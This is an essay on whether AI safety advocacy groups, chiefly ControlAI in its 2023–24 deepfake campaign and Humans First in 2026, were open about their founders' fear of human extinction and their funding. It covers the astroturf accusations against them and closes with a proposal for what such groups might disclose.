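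PauseAI needs to know how often people change their minds, and it could easily be misled by looking only at those who stay. Suppose 100 people join over jobs, and 10 of them already fear extinction. A year later, 60 have left, all of them from the other 90. The share who fear extinction would have risen from 10% to 25%, although nobody had changed their mind. About 200 people apply to volunteer with PauseAI every month. It could ask them all what they fear most about AI, and ask again a year later, even if they have left.

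## Honesty and opportunism: ControlAI's deepfake campaign and Humans First

Critics have accused both ControlAI and Humans First of hiding their real aims. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024, and Humans First organised protests against data centres in 2026. Someone who signs a statement about deepfakes or protests against a data centre may not know that people who fear extinction from AI helped to start the campaign, whereas anyone who joins PauseAI over jobs can easily find out that its leaders have that fear.

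### A ban along the whole supply chain

ControlAI wanted governments to ban deepfakes at every stage, from the company that trains a model to the person who posts the result. Miotti and Wasil (2024) argue in *Combatting deepfakes* that only a few companies can build a powerful image generator, but billions of people could use one, and some apps make a fake in under 30 seconds. They argue that a law punishing only users would come too late for the victims, who often never learn who made the images.

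Under the proposal, making or spreading a deepfake would be a crime, and victims could sue. Developers would be liable for negligence unless they had taken reasonable steps to stop their models from producing deepfakes, shown that users could not easily bypass those steps, and kept illegal material out of the training data. Companies that host models or rent out computing power would have to identify customers who make deepfakes and cut them off, much as banks must check their customers and report suspected money laundering.

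One of the report's examples is a high school in New Jersey, where more than 30 girls learned in October 2023 that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. The state had no law against it. Miotti and Wasil's proposed law would have made the boys and any company that had negligently supplied the tool liable.

The law would also have changed how companies release AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch what users do and withdraw access, but it loses that control once people download the model. Miotti and Wasil expected their law to leave malicious users with only services that companies supervise. Many people who fear extinction from AI want similar controls for a different reason. The report's conclusion hints at this wider purpose when it mentions guardrails against "ever-evolving threats from AI", but the argument never mentions extinction.

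ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* says that 64 legislators from Westminster and the devolved parliaments publicly backed the policy. It also lists a supportive motion in the Scottish Parliament, draft bills for Britain and the United States, and a global coalition, "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere", that ControlAI says it spearheaded. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* describes that coalition, the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, as the institute's own project, with ControlAI as a supporter. The partners included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Plan International, which had reasons to oppose deepfakes unrelated to superintelligence.

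ControlAI lists Alex Sobel, Ben Lake, Lord Browne and Baroness Kidron as supporters of its deepfake campaign. Lake, Browne and Kidron later signed its statement on extinction risk, and Sobel introduced its bill to ban superintelligence. This looks like a success for starting with present harms. It also seems hard to reconcile with Leticia García Martínez's account that ControlAI began its briefings with no contacts in Parliament. However, the general election of July 2024 had removed many of the earlier supporters, and she may have been describing her own team.

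Four names on both statements don't show that the deepfake campaign changed anyone's mind, because legislators interested in technology might have signed both anyway. ControlAI could find out more by checking whether the deepfake supporters it later briefed were more likely to sign than other legislators.

### The letter that Critch organised

On 21 February 2024 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published an open letter against deepfakes. Claims Journal (2024) reported that he had put it together. The letter's title and some of its wording match ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), a policy post from three weeks earlier.

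*Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) asked governments to criminalise all deepfake child pornography, even when the children are fictional. It also called for penalties for anyone who knowingly creates or spreads harmful deepfakes, and liability for developers and distributors whose safeguards are too easy to get round. Two days later the letter had more than 850 signatures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024), and it eventually collected 1,655.

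People from both AI safety and AI ethics signed the open letter. Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation* names Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work. VKTR's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* adds Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower.

Critch's letter was more open about motives than ControlAI's campaign. It began with experts' warnings that AI could cause "significant harm to humanity" and told readers that signers would have different reasons. The website that hosts it names Tallinn as its funder. Readers still had to guess that some signatories mainly feared extinction. But each person endorsed only the three demands, so Buolamwini could sign alongside Tallinn without accepting his reasons. Critch said that deepfakes were "already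 causing growing harm", according to The Hill.

### Were the claims true?

The campaign became controversial again in February 2026, when Gabriel Alfour wrote that ControlAI had started with short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, "to get things going funding-wise". Oliver Habryka replied that the deepfake campaign was misleading. He thought it made deepfakes look like a much bigger problem than they are, relied on "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and offered no arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and mainly wanted to slow AI down. He said that without the risk of extinction, heavily regulating AI because of deepfakes would obviously not be worth it.

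Alfour answered that the harms were real. He said that deepfakes make fraud and identity theft easier, and that most people find it abhorrent to make pornography of someone without consent. ControlAI, he said, had written its main page for the general public and published the full arguments in its report. He asked Habryka how serious he thought the campaign had made deepfakes look, and invited him to make his case about drawbacks and benefits.

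Habryka and Alfour argued about whether the claims were accurate and whether ControlAI cared about deepfakes. These are separate questions, since a campaign could describe a harm accurately even if its staff didn't care about it. Both raise the further question of whether ControlAI was obliged to tell its audience its main motive.

Habryka has a fair complaint about the statistics. ControlAI told readers that deepfake sexual content rose by more than 400% and deepfake fraud by 3000% between 2022 and 2023. Miotti and Wasil took the first figure from a website called Home Security Heroes and the second from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks. A rise of 3000% means 31 times as many cases, which could mean going from 10 to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. The campaign page gave no starting number, so its readers could not tell how common the fraud was.

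The page also said that no laws effectively targeted the creation and circulation of deepfakes. Yet Miotti and Wasil knew that Britain's Online Safety Act had outlawed sharing deepfake intimate images without consent, and they praised the Act as a good start. An ordinary reader would probably have concluded from the page that sharing such images was legal, although the word "effectively" makes the sentence defensible. ControlAI was more careful with legislators, telling them that existing law slowed the sharing of these images but did not stop their production.

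Habryka was wrong about the arguments, if the report counts as part of the campaign. Miotti and Wasil explained why they wanted to hold developers responsible, and they answered objections about free speech and watermarking AI images. But the report is weak on Habryka's main objection. Miotti and Wasil admit that nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it, so their law would have done little about the tools already in circulation. Neither they nor Habryka estimated how many deepfakes the law would prevent or how much it would burden people who use image generators lawfully.

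### Did ControlAI care, and what did it owe its audience?

Alfour's remark about funding is weak evidence of bad faith. Most charities choose their projects partly by what donors will pay for, and they can still care about those projects.

It is more revealing that ControlAI stopped its deepfake campaign after about six months. In April 2024 the British government announced a law against creating sexual deepfakes, but ControlAI had not won its central demand, liability for the companies that build and supply the models. The general election gave it a reason to stop that summer, but the long campaign it launched in March 2025 was about superintelligence. People who thought deepfakes were bad and extinction far worse would behave this way. Their concern about deepfakes would be sincere, but a women's organisation that planned its work around ControlAI's draft bill would have wanted to know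 that its partner might soon move on.

ControlAI was open about its fear that AI could cause human extinction. Just before the deepfake campaign, it had lobbied over the British government's AI Safety Summit. *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* lists among its achievements a speech in which the prime minister recognised extinction risk. ControlAI also lists its press coverage from October 2023, including headlines about a one-in-four chance that AI destroys humanity. An MP's researcher could have found this material in a few minutes. But ControlAI left extinction out of its deepfake page and the statement it asked legislators to support, and members of the public who read the page and wrote to their MP had no reason to search for it.

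How much this omission matters depends on which part of the proposal someone was judging. An MP can decide whether a man should be prosecuted for making fake nude pictures of a colleague without knowing what the bill's drafters think about superintelligence. Their views are more relevant to a rule that makes every company renting out computing power monitor its customers. If the rule would cost £100 million a year and prevent £60 million worth of harm from deepfakes, an MP who cares only about deepfakes should vote against it. A campaigner who believes the monitoring also lowers the risk of extinction might still think it worth the money, and the MP should know about that belief before relying on the campaigner's judgement.

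Alfour holds that people in AI policy must be open about their belief in extinction risk, and by that standard ControlAI should have been more open with its audience. He partly accepts this, since he lists the campaign among the times ControlAI came close to the avoidance he condemns. His defence against Habryka was the narrower claim that ControlAI had not misled anyone about deepfakes.

### How Humans First began

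The people who ran ControlAI's deepfake campaign also feared extinction. It is harder to say whose motive Humans First should disclose, because its founders, leaders and protesters are mostly different people with different worries.

Joe Allen, a technology writer on Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room*, started looking for a way to organise people against AI around May 2025. He told Transformer that he never believed AI would ruin everyone, but he found the warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on. That summer he began discussing the idea with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety. Zhang and a colleague at the Center incorporated the new organisation in January 2026, and the Center lent it start-up money.

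Members of the Center asked around for someone to lead the conservative half. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs another AI safety group, recommended Amy Kremer. She had helped organise the rally before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Steinhauser wanted her because she was good at bringing large numbers of ordinary people together.

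In March the group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from big AI companies and their investors, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. That demand had little to do with extinction. The article described about 75 people meeting in a Manhattan church that month. Audience members raised other concerns, such as electricity prices. A student told Spitfire News that AI might take away entry-level jobs.

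A month later Humans First became an openly conservative group with Kremer in charge. She told the conservative *Washington Examiner* that left and right use different language and work in different ways, so the joint version had never been practical (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Allen left because he wanted a nonpartisan group. Alex McCoy, who had led its left wing, has also left.

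In May more than 60 supporters of President Trump signed a Humans First letter that asked him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. By the summer Kremer's group was organising against data centres and planning a bus tour. Far more people were angry about data centres, but the issue was much further from the founders' concerns than the letter had been.

### The astroturf charge

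During the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, called Humans First "a censorship power play" in a post that received more than 21 million views. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds advanced models, called the article Sacks had shared "troubling".

Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer whom Transformer also identifies as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, made his case in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier, his own highly partisan publication. He says that effective altruists could not sell regulation to conservatives themselves, so they built a group that looked populist. He also says that the founders kept quiet about their jobs at the Center for AI Safety, and that most of the people on the group's Instagram account worked for allied organisations. He accepts that Bannon and other conservatives already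 held their views on AI, but says that the founders "harvested them".

Sacks was making a broader version of the charge before Humans First existed, arguing in November 2025 that a network of wealthy donors had manufactured public distrust of AI, according to Fortune (2025). He also has a political stake, since by April 2026 he had launched his own AI super PAC, a fund for spending on elections, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

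The people he accused denied it. Allen said nobody had recruited him as a stooge. The Center for AI Safety replied that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better." Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the group had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose foundation funds much AI safety work, and that she didn't know who he was.

Kremer's answer leaves out that Moskovitz's foundation had given the Center more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Months after that interview, Humans First still had not repaid the Center's loan. Kremer would not tell Transformer how large the loan was, and the group did not answer a question about other funders. This doesn't prove that any of Moskovitz's money reached Humans First, but the group's refusal to publish the figures makes that harder to rule out.

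Schachtel has some grounds for calling Humans First astroturf, because professionals organised and funded it while advertising it as a movement of everyday people. But he is wrong to conclude that the public feeling behind it is fake. Half of Republicans and about half of Democrats told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, and a small network of nonprofits could not have persuaded that many people. His censorship claim is weaker still, because he cites no Humans First proposal to control political speech.

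The protesters in New Jersey were certainly real. More than 30 of them stood in wildfire smoke and heavy rain to oppose a data centre in Kenilworth, one of them in a wheelchair with an oxygen tank. Local groups had signed themselves up for the national day of protest, and hardly anyone there knew more about Humans First than its name. (A political consultant claimed that such protesters were AI-generated, apparently wrongly.)

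*From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in the *Miami Herald*, describes other people who became active for their own reasons. A pastor in Austin, Texas, got involved after a friend's relationship with an AI companion nearly ended a marriage. He then held a discussion at his church with the head of a nonprofit that has donors linked to effective altruism, so the funded organisation helped him act on a concern he already had.

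Humans First could still misrepresent people like these. The Kenilworth crowd had come to stop a building, so if Kremer told a member of Congress that they wanted the government to approve AI models before release, she would be guessing.

### What the allies did not know

Some progressives had emailed Renee Spaziani before the Kenilworth protest because they had heard that Humans First was close to conservative movements whose causes they opposed. She went ahead with the protest without knowing about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally. The facts were public, but a local organiser whose protest shared a national group's name should have been able to learn them from the group.

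Spitfire News, which is sympathetic to the left, had noticed something similar in Manhattan. The three organisers who spoke all came from left-wing activism, while Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. The organisers stressed that the group was nonpartisan but mentioned only briefly that it supported the Florida AI Bill of Rights, which would stop children from opening companion chatbot accounts without a parent's permission. Nearly everyone in the room had just raised a hand to say they were worried about mass surveillance, and Spitfire News pointed out that enforcing such a rule would probably require everyone to prove their age online.

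So disclosing the fear of extinction would not have satisfied this audience. The speakers did tell them that AI might surpass human intelligence and kill everyone, and an organiser named the Center for AI Safety when asked about funding. The progressives had more reason to ask who would enforce the laws they were supporting, while the conservatives cared more about the donors.

### Leicht's warning about opportunism

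Anton Leicht predicted much of this trouble in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* in May 2025. He warned that AI policy groups were damaging themselves by adopting President Trump's language after years of addressing Democrats, calling their proposals "America First" and promising to beat China. He argued that political professionals could see what these groups were doing and would stop treating them as neutral experts without accepting them as allies, and that Democrats would remember it when they returned to power. He thought the groups were especially likely to do it badly because few of their staff had worked in party politics and they had no spokesperson Republicans already trusted.

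Kremer solves that last problem. Nobody can plausibly accuse her of pretending to support Trump, and within weeks of becoming chair she had Bannon's signature on a letter about powerful models. Leicht thought concern for American workers genuinely connected AI policy with Trump's movement, and he did not say that every appeal to the right was opportunistic.

But the change of leadership did not end the suspicion. Transformer reports that the conservative rebranding may even have made it worse, and the group's later focus on data centres raised tensions with free-market conservatives. Progressives had also become uneasy. Critics remained suspicious despite Kremer's sincerity about children and technology companies, because they were asking why the Center for AI Safety had started the group.

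Leicht also feared that groups like this would undermine support that already existed. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a bill. He thinks they did so because they believed ordinary people opposed the ban, and its supporters had no good reply. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year building groups on the populist right, supporters of the ban could have dismissed calls to Congress against it as the work of those donors.

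Sacks's November 2025 post complicates this argument because he dismissed public distrust as manufactured without needing Humans First as an example. Humans First did give him a better example, since it had incorporation papers and a loan he could point to.

### Data centres and claims that campaigners think are false

Many people oppose data centres because of claims they have heard about water and electricity, some of which are false. A campaigner who fears extinction from AI may be tempted to welcome that opposition anyway. Neither Leicht nor Schachtel discusses this temptation.

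Andy Masley, an effective altruist who worries about advanced AI, is known for correcting such claims. In a 2026 essay he explains why he won't play along with them for the sake of AI safety. His examples include the belief that every question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water, and a well-known headline that suggested a data centre's water use had made people's taps run dry, when the story was about damage from the centre's construction.

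His main reason is that AI safety advocates already ask people to believe something very strange. Listeners will consider the argument about extinction only if they trust the speaker on simple matters they can check. If they catch her repeating a false figure about water, they can reasonably suspect she chose her views on extinction in the same way. She would also attract the wrong supporters, people who think chatbots waste enormous resources producing rubbish and so dismiss AI as useless.

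Masley also doubts that stopping data centres would help. A company that one county rejects can usually build in another. He cites Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year state ban on data centres would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours. Companies train the most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and as far as Masley knows, no local campaign has blocked one of them. A politician who supports a local ban can claim to be tough on AI without doing anything about the models. Masley says he could be badly wrong if the protests led to a national halt with strict export controls.

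These doubts apply more clearly to Humans First's strategy than to its honesty. People can oppose a data centre without repeating a false statistic, since residents may reasonably dislike noise or a large building near their homes. Masley says that no AI safety group he knows of spreads the misleading figures, and that nobody senior in the field has asked him to stop correcting them.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, by contrast, argues that the corrections are well meant but do AI safety more harm than good, because people hear experts telling the uneducated public what to think. This is a good argument for not interrupting a rally to correct a figure for water use. It doesn't justify printing a false number on a leaflet, or dodging the subject when a resident asks whether the number is true. An organiser could follow the advice on tone and still keep to Masley's rule.

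### What a group would have to disclose

A campaign that leads with a present harm could answer most of the charge by telling supporters, in a few sentences before they sign, who started and paid for it, what those people fear most, and whether they plan to use the support for anything else. On its deepfake page, ControlAI might have said that it also campaigned against AI that could cause human extinction, and that it thought some of the controls in its bill would help with that danger too.

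Some people would decline to sign after reading such a notice, but they are largely the ones who would feel cheated if they found out later, so the campaign loses less than it seems. An organisation such as Plan International would need more than a notice, because it lends its reputation and staff. It would want to know how long the safety group intended to stay involved.

No group on record does all of this, though several do part of it:

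| Group or campaign | What it told people | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, deepfakes, 2023–24 | Its policy, and its fear of extinction in other campaigns | Any mention of extinction in the deepfake campaign's appeals |
| Critch's letter, 2024 | That signers had different reasons, and that AI might harm humanity | That some signers mainly feared extinction |
| Humans First, 2026 | Its origin and loan when asked, and the danger of extinction at a meeting | The size of the loan and whether it has other funders |
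| PauseAI US | That it accepts members for any reason, and that Holly Elmore's own main fear is extinction | Nothing comparable on motives |

*Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign* (Cumming, 2024) announced that the singer Annie Lennox had joined the deepfake campaign. A note for editors below the announcement described the Future of Life Institute as best known for its open letter asking for a pause in AI development. A journalist would have understood from the note that the institute had wider aims, but the note did not explain how the pause was connected with deepfakes.

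ControlAI has since removed the problem by giving up campaigns on other harms. It now introduces itself by saying that "humanity's extinction is possible", so a legislator who meets its staff knows what they want and why.

Disclosure of funding is worse, including among groups that don't lead with present harms. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, has publicly named one donor, Anthropic. Anthropic gave $20 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. Public First Action sends money to three political committees, one called Jobs and Democracy. If it has kept to Anthropic's condition, the money it sends them for federal elections must come from donors it has not named.
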